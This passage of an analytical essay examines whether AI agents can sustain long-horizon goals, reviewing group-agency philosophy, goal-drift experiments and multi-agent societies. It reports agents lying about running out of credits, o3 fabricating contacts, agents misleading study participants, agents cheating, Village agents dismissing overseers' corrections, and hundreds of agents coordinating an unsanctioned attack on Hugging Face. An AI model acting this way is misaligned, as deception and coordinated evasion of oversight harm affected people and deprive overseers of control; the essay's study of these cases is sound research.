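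If this reasoning is right, the danger of a harmful goal depends partly on where it came from. A goal that one session picked up by chance would probably fade over later sessions, unless that session wrote it down and later ones were inclined to follow it. A harmful tendency that the model acquired in training would survive without a routine or a record, because every new session would already have it.

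## Whose goal an organization pursues

A system of many agents could pursue a harmful goal that none of its members would recognize as their own. People often speak as if groups had purposes, saying that a university department is searching for a metaphysician or that one country intends to improve relations with another. In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth asks whether such talk only summarizes what the individuals want and do. If it does, examining every member of a group would reveal every goal the group had.

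### Members, leaders, charters and tendencies

In a mountain-rescue team, every member wants to find the missing walker, so the search continues even if one drops out. On a racing yacht, perhaps only the owner cares about winning, and the crew sail for their wages. The yacht keeps racing as long as he pays them, but if he dies, his heir may sell it.

A charter can outlast everyone who cared about its goal. An almshouse may still house twelve poor widows because a merchant asked for this in his will four hundred years ago. The present trustees don't need to feel strongly about widows, as long as they follow the will. But they have to interpret it, since the merchant never considered whether a divorced woman should qualify. They might also be able to ignore it without consequences if no court or regulator is checking.

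A group with a goal, rather than a mere tendency to produce some outcome, changes course when something prevents or undoes that outcome. The rescue team would try a different path if a river blocked the first one, and the trustees would rebuild the almshouse after a fire. Drivers in a town produce a traffic jam every morning, but the jam is nobody's goal, because they wouldn't try to cause another one if the council widened the road.

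The files in the ten-day research project at Salesforce worked something like a charter. Nijkamp and colleagues write that the files also kept the agent within its instructions, because they specified who was in charge and what kinds of decisions the agent could not make.

### Three judges and an inconsistent majority

One might expect a group's view on any question to be whatever most of its members think. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe a court where this doesn't work. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if he had a valid contract and broke it, and otherwise he isn't. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) set out the votes, with the law itself as one of the questions:

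| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Do these two together decide liability? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. Most of the judges think there was a contract, most think the defendant broke it, and all agree that a contract and a breach together would make him liable, yet most think he isn't liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

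The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, and then drawing the conclusion the law requires. It then finds him liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. If the judges vote only on liability, he wins by two votes to one. Kornhauser and Sager point out that the choice of procedure decides a case like this.

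A group that votes separately on each premise of an argument can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a charity's three trustees agree that it should open a branch in a town only if the town needs one, the charity can afford it and there are people to run it. Each trustee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the branch. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so voting on the conditions commits the charity to opening it.

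The trustees could get into this position gradually, by voting on the need in January, the money in February and the staff in March. In April they would have to open the branch or go back on an earlier vote. If they followed the majority every time, the charity would contradict itself. A group that wants its decisions to stay consistent over time must therefore sometimes overrule what its members currently think.

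In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond courts. No procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of judgments if it has to work whatever consistent opinions its members hold, give all members equal weight, and settle each question by applying the same rule to the members' answers to that question. Voting on premises avoids this result by using different rules for different questions. The group votes on some and deduces the answers to the others.

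In their later book *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) conclude that some groups really are agents, over and above the people in them. They mean that an organized group can form judgments and act on them even when nobody could work out those judgments from the members' opinions on the same question. They don't mean that the group has a mysterious mind of its own.

In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) objects that this overlooks how members act when they care about the result. Suppose Judge 2 knows that the court will vote on the premises, and wants the defendant to win. He can vote that there was no contract, although he believes there was one. Two judges now reject the contract, so the defendant isn't liable. To predict the verdict, we need to know what Judge 2 wants and how he expects the others to vote, and treating the court as an agent hides this. In *What do aggregation results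 really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) also denies that such voting results refute the view that group agency reduces to individuals. He argues that List and Pettit rely on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention.

The critics may be right that the votes and the procedure together explain everything the group does, but the inspector would still need to examine the procedure as well as the members. If she only questioned the three trustees about the branch, she could hear three sincere objections and fail to predict that the charity would open it. An inspector could make the same mistake with a harness that puts separate questions to several AI agents and combines their answers by a fixed rule.

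### Organizations whose goals change

A procedure can also replace the goal it was meant to serve. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Organizations train their staff to follow rules and reward them for it, because the rules usually serve a purpose. In time, staff may value the rules for their own sake and follow them even when doing so defeats their purpose. One of Merton's examples was Bernt Balchen, the pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Officials denied him US citizenship because he hadn't lived in the country for five years without a break, even though he had been away on an American expedition to Antarctica.

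Leaders' interests can change an organization's goal too. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. A large party needs full-time officials, who gain skills and control of funds and newspapers that ordinary members lack. These officials also come to depend on their posts, so they avoid putting the organization at risk even when its original goal would justify it. Michels chose parties committed to democracy because they should have been the least likely to come under the control of a few leaders. He concluded that a few leaders come to control every large organization. Later researchers found exceptions, including an American printers' union in which two internal parties regularly competed for office.

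An organization that achieves its goal may adopt a new one instead of closing. Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. By 1955 a huge trial had found that the vaccine worked. The charity still had thousands of volunteers and a very successful way of raising money, and in 1958 it turned to fighting birth defects.

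It is debatable whether this was drift, because the charity's leaders chose the new goal openly and both goals concerned children's health. Testers of AI agents have a similar difficulty, because an agent has to adjust its smaller goals during a long task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that this makes adapting hard to distinguish from drifting, and that testers have no standard criterion for goal drift.

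### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by setting up a test with two goals that plainly conflict. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund, where high profits and low carbon emissions required buying different shares. The agent's standing instructions assigned it one goal. As it traded, it received news stories and emails that favoured the other, such as complaints from investors about poor returns. None of them directly told the agent to change its goal.

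The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the researchers used a stronger prompt, telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other.

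The stronger prompt was less effective when the agent had to switch goals. In another test, agents had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to their main goal of low emissions and sell their high-emission shares. The longer they had pursued profits, the more they drifted from the main goal. They were more likely to keep the old shares than to buy more of them, so a score based only on purchases would have missed much of the drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the main goal after 16 simulated quarters of seeking profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to it after 64.

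To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the profit-seeking phase with one long, meaningless message. This caused little drift, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. When they replaced only the agent's own past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They consider this suggestive evidence that agents drift by continuing the pattern of what they have already done. If so, the agents, like Merton's officials, keep doing something after it has stopped serving the goal.

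Newer models did better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then gave each model the full record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it take over from there. Several models that had been steady on their own now drifted too. Some recognized the right goal but didn't fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently did. In a harder version, where the goal also changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

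Clearer instructions helped some models. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when told explicitly that the budget included the shares it already held. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, while messages and patients' deaths put pressure on the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned goal, and most recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Few people would want a hospital to work this way, so an agent that resists drift is not necessarily safe. Menon and colleagues warn that a steadier agent could also pursue a deceptive goal for longer.

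Drift may also depend on what a model already tends to value. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and 12 programming requests, and counted how often they broke the rule. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. Without such comments, GPT-5 mini followed a rule to pass on users' records without anonymizing them, but it broke that rule almost every time when comments appealed to privacy. It rarely broke the opposite rule when comments argued for more useful data. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure. The tests covered only three pairs of values, all related to safety, so they can't show whether agents also drift towards other preferences.

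Drift doesn't have to keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the responses of three smaller models diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for keeping to the goal. They fitted a line to the change in divergence D from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + bD

If a is positive and b is negative, divergence grows when small and shrinks when large, settling around −a/b. For one model, this level was 20.4 without reminders of the goal and 17.6 with them. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, so they are weak evidence of what happens over thousands.

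Reminders are most useful when the goal has disappeared from the context window. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes this from a failure in which the goal is still in the window but the agent has lost track of what it refers to. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that agents never broke a standing rule they could see, broke it in 30% of runs after a summary replaced their history, and obeyed it again when the harness restored it. A second agent can also watch the first and correct it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains an agent to do this, because a check at the end may find drift only after much wasted work. Gradual drift is hard to catch earlier, since each step can look reasonable.

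### Could an institution keep one goal for a million years?

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were developed, people could build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years with almost no drift. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The claim is only about what would be possible.

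Storing the goal is the easiest part. Comparing several copies of a file would correct independent errors, as voting did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, and keeping the copies far apart would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

A stored text still needs interpretation, as the almshouse trustees found, so the paper proposes storing an AI mind that understands the goal in detail. When a hard question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy, tell it the relevant facts and ask it to decide. The copy could answer new questions as a leader can, but like a charter it would not have changed since it was stored.

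AI workers would carry out the decisions, and the institution would often reset them to an earlier, well-tested state. Workers that needed long experience would have supervisors with less experience, who would be less likely to have drifted in the same way. Several copies could also vote, which would remove random changes in their goals. If the workers really shared the institution's goal, they would have no careers to protect, so Michels's problem would not arise. They would also stop if the goal required it, unlike a charity that looks for a new cause.

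A small version of the fresh judge already exists. In the Salesforce project, a reviewer with no memory of the earlier conversation examined the agent's plans and evidence. In 30 reviews, it made seven critical findings. In one review, it found that a planned set of tasks could reward a model for satisfying the automatic checker without solving the problem. But people designed the process, and it had to work for only ten days.

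The larger proposal depends on several assumptions. People would first have to solve the problem of giving AGI the intended goal. The institution would need enough military and economic power that nobody else could overthrow it, which a large majority of the world's powers provide in the paper's scenario. Above all, its AI systems would have to be far steadier than present agents, or their supervisors would have to catch nearly every serious change. An institution with a constant risk of failure would need to keep that risk to about one in 1.4 million per year or less to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

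The experiments suggest two ways the safeguards could fail. Voting wouldn't correct drift that moved every copy in the same direction, as pressure towards privacy did with GPT-5 mini in most runs. A fresh judge might also inherit drift from the record it had to read. The paper partly anticipates this and suggests telling several copies about the situation in different ways and comparing their answers. If some argument reliably changed their goals, the institution could keep its systems from encountering that argument, and in the extreme case stop all philosophical and technological progress. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out every source of drift, because an AGI may have to keep learning and its goals may not be separate from the rest of its thinking.

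The institution wouldn't need all this reliability at the start. According to the paper, it could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to improve. Nobody has tested current agents for nearly that long. The longest profit-seeking phase in the experiments by Arike and colleagues represented 16 years of trading, but the agent's record of it was only about as long as a novel.

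## Arrangements that AI agents form among themselves

The projects described so far show only that AI agents can use institutions that people have designed, just as a clerk can work well from an insurance company's manual without being able to write one. The reassuring argument depends partly on whether agents would build such institutions themselves.

Some agents only follow the structure they are given. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society with tens of thousands of agents. Its designers built the market and set the education each job required, and people could steer the agents. Better-educated agents tended to be richer, but the agents had not invented schools or wages.

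Other agents decide for themselves what a structure leaves unspecified, as the compiler agents did when they chose their own tasks. They don't always succeed, as Cursor found when it gave its agents equal status.

An institution that agents created without being asked would be stronger evidence. Looking for one used to be hard because, as *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (2021) points out, most designers of multi-agent systems created the institutions themselves. Some recent experiments let the agents decide more.

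### Bargaining over one computer

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate tasks and one shared computer. Each agent had to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation, without seeing the source code. The agent could find out what the program did only by running it, which required time on the shared computer. In the basic version, each agent had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task and did up to four tasks in a row.

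Before each round of work, the agents that wanted the computer said how long they wanted it for (at most five minutes), which place in the queue they wanted and what they would pay. They could send one another private messages before voting on the order. Waiting in the queue used up an agent's time, but negotiating didn't. The agents had instructions to rank requests mainly by price, but no fixed rule for ties.

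The agents made their own rules. One proposed settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established practice. In a different run, two agents using the model Kimi K3 both bid 1,000 credits. The group's convention put the shorter request first, which favoured the agent that wanted 120 seconds over the one that wanted 150. The agent that wanted 150 seconds objected that its deadline was closer, and that the group had adopted the convention when the shorter request also had the closer deadline. The other replied that it had once accepted losing a place to this same agent under the convention. For requests of equal length, the convention compared deadlines, which the agents had instructions to keep private.

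Some agents also made deals with particular partners. They agreed to take turns, promised to give way later, or turned down a better place in order to keep a promise. Agents using Claude Opus 5 showed concern for reputation in 30% of negotiating rounds and formed coalitions in 14%. Agents using GLM-5.3, another recent model, showed concern for reputation in 6% and formed coalitions in 27%. Agents using two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, did neither, and giving Luna more time to reason made no difference.

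The researchers compared memory that lasted for one round, for a whole task and across several tasks. With GLM-5.3, coalitions, claims about reputation, returned favours and loyalty to a coalition all fell to zero when memory did not last across rounds. This is unsurprising, since a promise about the next round is worth little if nobody will remember it.

The instructions probably exaggerated the difference, though. They told agents without memory not to claim or imply that anyone had said anything in an earlier round, so an obedient agent could hardly appeal to its reputation. A separate program helped agents with memory by condensing their older history, and it was instructed to preserve promises about future rounds and any agreed rule for ties. The result therefore shows that agents will use such arrangements when their records preserve them, but not that they would have kept the right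 records themselves.

The deals often gave way to bidding wars later in a run. Kumar and colleagues think their design may be part of the reason, because the report an agent received after each task encouraged it to drop any strategy that hadn't led to a finished program. No model finished its first task, so even a useful partnership counted as a failure.

In the version of the experiment where agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of their negotiating that involved making or citing general rules rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. In the version with fixed bids, it fell from 48% to 37%. The researchers suspect that agents who could revise their bids came to rely on rules because repeated haggling gained them so little.

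### Whether these are institutions

Kumar and colleagues follow the economist Douglass North and count as an institution any rule, norm or commitment that the agents devised themselves and that still affects later rounds. By this definition, an agreement between two agents to take turns is an institution. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which institutions are continuing processes that interpret, enforce and revise their own norms. The agents that argued over 120 and 150 seconds were interpreting a norm, and one of them wanted to revise it, but the researchers have not yet tested whether agents punish rule-breakers.

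Agents may try to enforce rules but lack the means. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems. Some agents learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread. Other agents tried to stop it but didn't have the tools.

The groups in SCARCE also had the same members throughout, so their rules never had to continue after new members joined, as a newspaper's routines do. The rules about ties seem better described as "conventions" and the coalitions as "deals", because "institution" suggests that they would last, which nobody has tested.

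It is also unclear whether the arrangements helped the group, since the researchers did not compare them with a central scheduler. Some of the arrangements clearly put other agents at a disadvantage. In 6% of rounds with the model GLM-5.2, agents favoured a coalition partner over others with much the same requests.

A designer may create a group's structure by accident. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) developed a statistical test for whether agents form an integrated group or are just a collection of individuals. He applied it to a guessing game in which agents couldn't communicate directly. Groups without special prompts showed little coordinated alignment, but changing the prompts made them more integrated.

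### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Agents that ran out of energy died. The designers supplied a town hall, a constitution, bans on theft and violence, and a rule that proposals needed 70% of the vote. Agents could choose which laws to propose, but they did so through an institution the designers had given them.

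| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Violence | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | Medium | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 |

The figures come from one run of each town, though Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had broadly similar results. The town hall alone was not enough. The GPT-5-mini agents had the same town hall as the Claude agents but died without casting a vote.

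The Claude town was orderly, but its lawmaking was less impressive than the number of articles suggests, because its agents cast 98% of their votes in favour. It also had the most confirmed deception of any town, with 18 cases in which an agent that still had credits claimed to have run out, and usually asked for more. Agents in all five towns could design new tools for everyone in their town to use, but they added only two in total and used them nine times.

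The agents in the mixed town went furthest beyond what its designers had supplied. They approved a proposal to create a new member, and the town hall recorded this as done, but the newcomer never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing a welcome protocol, a law on preserving the town's history and a letter of greeting. One agent using Claude also published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions, made four predictions to check later, and cited four earlier papers written in the town, one of them by another Claude agent. The researchers call this a self-organized research programme of two agents. That is a generous description of a few papers, but the work did go beyond what the town's rules required.

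Agents also talked about deals much more often than they completed them. In the Grok town they made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but across all five towns the researchers could confirm only two completed trades, and in one of these the recipient returned the credits. The SCARCE percentages should also be read with caution, because language models produced them by classifying what agents wrote. Some agents in SCARCE gave up a better place to keep a promise, but the count of coalitions doesn't show how many held.

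### The AI Village

The AI Village has run for much longer, operating every weekday since 1 April 2025, according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has a computer with internet access, a memory file and a place in a group chat. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. When Kozobarich described it in 2026 in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents working eight hours a day.

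People have been involved throughout, though less as the models improved. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park while the public could still advise them in the chat. After the organizers closed the chat to the public, the agents recruited 39 people for a psychology experiment of their own design. The organizers still set the goals and stepped in when agents gave up or got stuck. They also stopped the agents from misleading the participants about payment and ethical approval. According to a summary on AI Digest's site, written by Claude and possibly containing errors, the experiment needed 126 participants and left out the conditions it was meant to compare.

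Working as a group gave the agents little advantage. In a few trials, the organizers gave a Village goal to one agent working alone, and it was typically about as effective as the whole group. OpenAI's o3 once invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents treated it as real and lost more than eight hours. The organizers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading false information.

Without being asked, the agents wrote handoff notes, guides for newcomers, lists of lessons and histories of the Village. However, Kozobarich found that they didn't point new agents to the guides and kept rediscovering lessons they had already written down. The hospital programme I-PASS made the incoming doctor repeat the main points of a handoff back, but the Village agents left out any step to make sure somebody had read what they wrote.

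The agents' shared memory influenced them more when it was wrong. They once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When people told them it didn't exist, they took the correction as an attempt to make them doubt their own experience. An agent later wrote in a history of the Village that they had chosen to trust "their collective experience over official pronouncements". A group that trusts its own records over its overseers' word would be harder to correct, though here the overseers still controlled the computers.

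The Village has lasted for over a year, but the agents' arrangements don't explain why. People pay for the computers, choose most of the goals and start the sessions. When one agent kept stopping early, it needed repeated automatic reminders to start working again.

### What one week can show

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused on 7 to 13 July.

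One case is enough to show that hundreds of agents can coordinate when nobody has assigned them to, and against the wishes of the people in charge, but it is very little evidence of whether they could keep it up for years. An arrangement with a 1% chance of breaking down each day will last a week 93% of the time, but a year less than 3% of the time. If the daily chance is 0.01%, it will last a week 99.9% of the time and a year 96% of the time. A group that held together for a week could easily have either chance of breaking down.

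The incident is also a selected case, since a group that fell apart after an hour would not have attracted investigators.

### Copying human organizations

Language models learn from text that includes many constitutions, meeting minutes and staff handbooks. Agents may therefore write such documents by imitating their training text, without having worked out what their own group needs. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) tells students to critically examine any claim that applies human concepts such as self-organization to groups of agents.

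The unread guides and the letter to a nonexistent newcomer look like imitation. So does the behavior of agents in an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, which Kozobarich describes. The agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

SCARCE is harder to explain this way, because agents relied more on rules in the version where haggling could go on longer, which suggests they were responding to their situation. But they could also have learned from human writing that people make rules when haggling drags on. The lack of coalitions among cheaper models doesn't rule out imitation either, since those models may be worse at it.

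A rule that settles ties works regardless of where the agents got it. People also copy arrangements, and a new chess club often borrows its constitution from an older one. Where an arrangement came from matters more for predicting when it will fail. Imitation should work best where people have written about a similar problem, and it may miss what they seldom write down, such as a colleague telling a new employee which file to read first.

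An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could start a group of agents with a familiar rule that works badly in their situation, such as doing the shortest job first when only the long jobs are urgent. Agents that follow rules because the rules help should soon replace it, while agents that mainly imitate should keep it longer. Weick and Gilfillan's groups of people dropped their difficult procedures by the fourth generation, which would give a rough standard for comparison.

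## Whether the argument from human institutions carries over to AI

The reply to the reassuring argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People have limited coherence.
2. People nevertheless complete projects that take years or decades.
3. External arrangements, such as records, divided work and organizations, explain much of this success.
4. These arrangements do not depend on traits that only people have.
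5. AI agents can use such arrangements or build them.
6. So limited coherence in a single AI agent is weak evidence that AI agents can't pursue long-horizon goals.

An invented example shows what "weak evidence" means here. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of AI could pursue a goal for years. She tests a single agent, and it loses track of its goal within a day. If 95% of the AIs that can't manage long projects would fail this test, and only 10% of those that can, she should lower her estimate to about 10%. But if long projects depend mainly on what surrounds the agents, most of the AIs that can manage them would also fail the test. If 80% of them would, she should lower her estimate only to about 46%.

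The fifth premise claims both that agents can use arrangements people give them and that they can build good ones themselves. The compiler and the translation of Bun clearly showed that agents can use them. There is much less evidence that agents can build good ones, which an agent with a goal its operators hadn't chosen would probably have to do.

### What the human cases support

People have limited coherence and still finish some long projects, so an agent's incoherence doesn't prove that it is safe. History can't show how often incoherent agents succeed, because the projects people remember are the finished ones.

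It is harder to say how much of the success comes from the arrangements. The best experiments concern short tasks, such as handing over patients at the end of a shift or proofreading a text by a deadline. Nobody has randomly assigned arrangements such as a publisher's contract to projects as long as a dictionary. Perhaps long projects succeed when somebody cares about them for long enough, and the files and committees are only a by-product of that person's work. Murray fits this explanation well, but Furnivall also had plenty of energy for the dictionary, and it nearly stalled under him. The arrangements probably explain a good deal, but a group of AI agents might lack whatever people contribute beyond them.

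### Learning and lasting motives

Someone who works on a project for ten years usually gets better at it. An AI agent's model stays the same between sessions unless its developer trains it further, so until then the agent can improve only through what it writes down, which may not be enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an experiment at Epoch AI, a research institute, in which models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played a complex board game and could keep notes on what they had learned. After 30 trials they had not improved, though most people would have. Notes did seem to help Claude Opus 4.6 with its Pokémon game, so they may convey facts about an opponent more easily than skill.

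An organization can partly make up for members who don't learn by changing its procedures or its staff. But in the AI projects so far, people have made many of these changes. Anthropic's staff rewrote Claudius's instructions after the shop lost money, and Sumner changed the procedures of the agents that were translating Bun. Whether AI agents can make such changes themselves matters less for a dictionary, whose editors could keep using methods settled in the early years, than for a new company that has to learn from its customers every week.

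People also have lasting motives. A woman who wants to finish her father's history of their village still wants to after a holiday, and doesn't need a note to remind her. A new session of an AI agent may have no comparable motive. It reads its goal from a file, and might have worked just as readily on a different goal.

However, a project doesn't need every worker to have a lasting motive. The crew of the racing yacht sailed for wages, and the trustees of the almshouse followed a will. A model's goal acquired in training would also be steadier than human motives in one way, because it would be present in every session, whereas people lose interest, fall ill and retire.

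### Who supplies the judgement

Agents could have good records and a sensible division of work and still depend on people to decide what is worth doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, offers some evidence from the company's own research staff, who use coding agents. OpenAI had an AI system classify the agents' tasks by how long they would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

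This figure doesn't show that the agents needed the help, because a researcher may step in just to save time. It also doesn't show what kind of help they got, since correcting a mistaken plan and supplying a missing file could both count as interventions. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, but this is limited evidence, because a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than the project's code.

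The agents have since needed less help. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates that they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that better models may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. It also reports that OpenAI specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. One of them thought he was still better than the agents at choosing ideas, but was not at all sure this would last.

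Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more directly. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in tabular data that could make a model's predictions unreliable. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 for model fees, rented processors and internet access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

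The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and collected reviews of their drafts by email. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, which meant rejection for both. The agents had started with ideas similar to the original authors', then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

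AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have handed the question to fresh agents that knew nothing about the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

Memory does not seem to have been the main problem. A software fault forced the harness to reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each reset lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the extra resets made the first agent's paper worse than the other's. The agents did lose track of some instructions, such as the nine-page limit, which both papers exceeded. The researchers count such drift among five main causes of failure. The records and restarts kept the agents working on their questions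 for six days, but did not make them good at research. The graders' most serious complaints were about the agents' choice of data and experiments and the conclusions they drew.

In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one commenter imagined a system that could solve many kinds of problem but could not break a new problem into ones it already knew how to solve. Such a system might do most tasks better than most people and still be unable to keep a long project going. He also pointed out that AI companies are trying to build systems without this weakness.

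Human organizations can also correct for poor judgement. A company's board can close a failing project even if its manager wants to continue, whereas the AI reviewers could only give advice. A harness could let a reviewer force the agent to start again, but this would help only if the reviewer could tell good research from bad. The experiment can't show whether it could, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

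Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's harness. The Claude agents had left more than half of their money unspent, and one had declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected it again. The new harness therefore restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and its paper had many of the same faults. The restarts made up for the agent's lack of persistence, but not for its poor judgment about how to use its time and money.

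After some pilot runs, the researchers had also asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness. It made broad changes based on a single run, and the changes did not seem to solve the main problems. This is direct evidence, though from only one attempt, that a model that works well inside a harness may be poor at designing one.

The study had only two questions and five runs. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and the median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would reach at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get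 stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which proved too pessimistic. Newer models may also have better judgement.

### Working for years without supervision

Five people can start a company and still be working on the same product three years later without taking orders from anyone. Nobody has shown a group of AI agents doing this. Most employees also need a manager to assign their tasks and keep the project on track, but the managers are people too, so a human organization as a whole directs itself. In the most successful AI projects so far, people have set the overall direction.

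A large recent experiment reduced people's role. From August to November 2026, more than 900 agents run by 35 laboratories did research on a shared platform called alphaXiv. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, people provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, created 229 chat rooms and reviewed one another's work. They also had their own journal, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers, and Maier credits them with founding it. A second iXBT article, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), also credits the agents but says elsewhere that one of the laboratories launched the journal. It is therefore unclear how much people contributed to founding it, and whether the journal shows that agents can build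 institutions or only work in them.

The agents' research was careful but not very original. According to the iXBT article, two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. The agents' studies scored higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10, against 7.00) but slightly lower for novelty (7.05, against 7.45). The AI judges may apply the same standards of rigour as the agents, so the large difference in rigour is weaker evidence than it appears. The agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and people had to sort through the results for those that deserved attention. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reports that the agents still needed human guidance.

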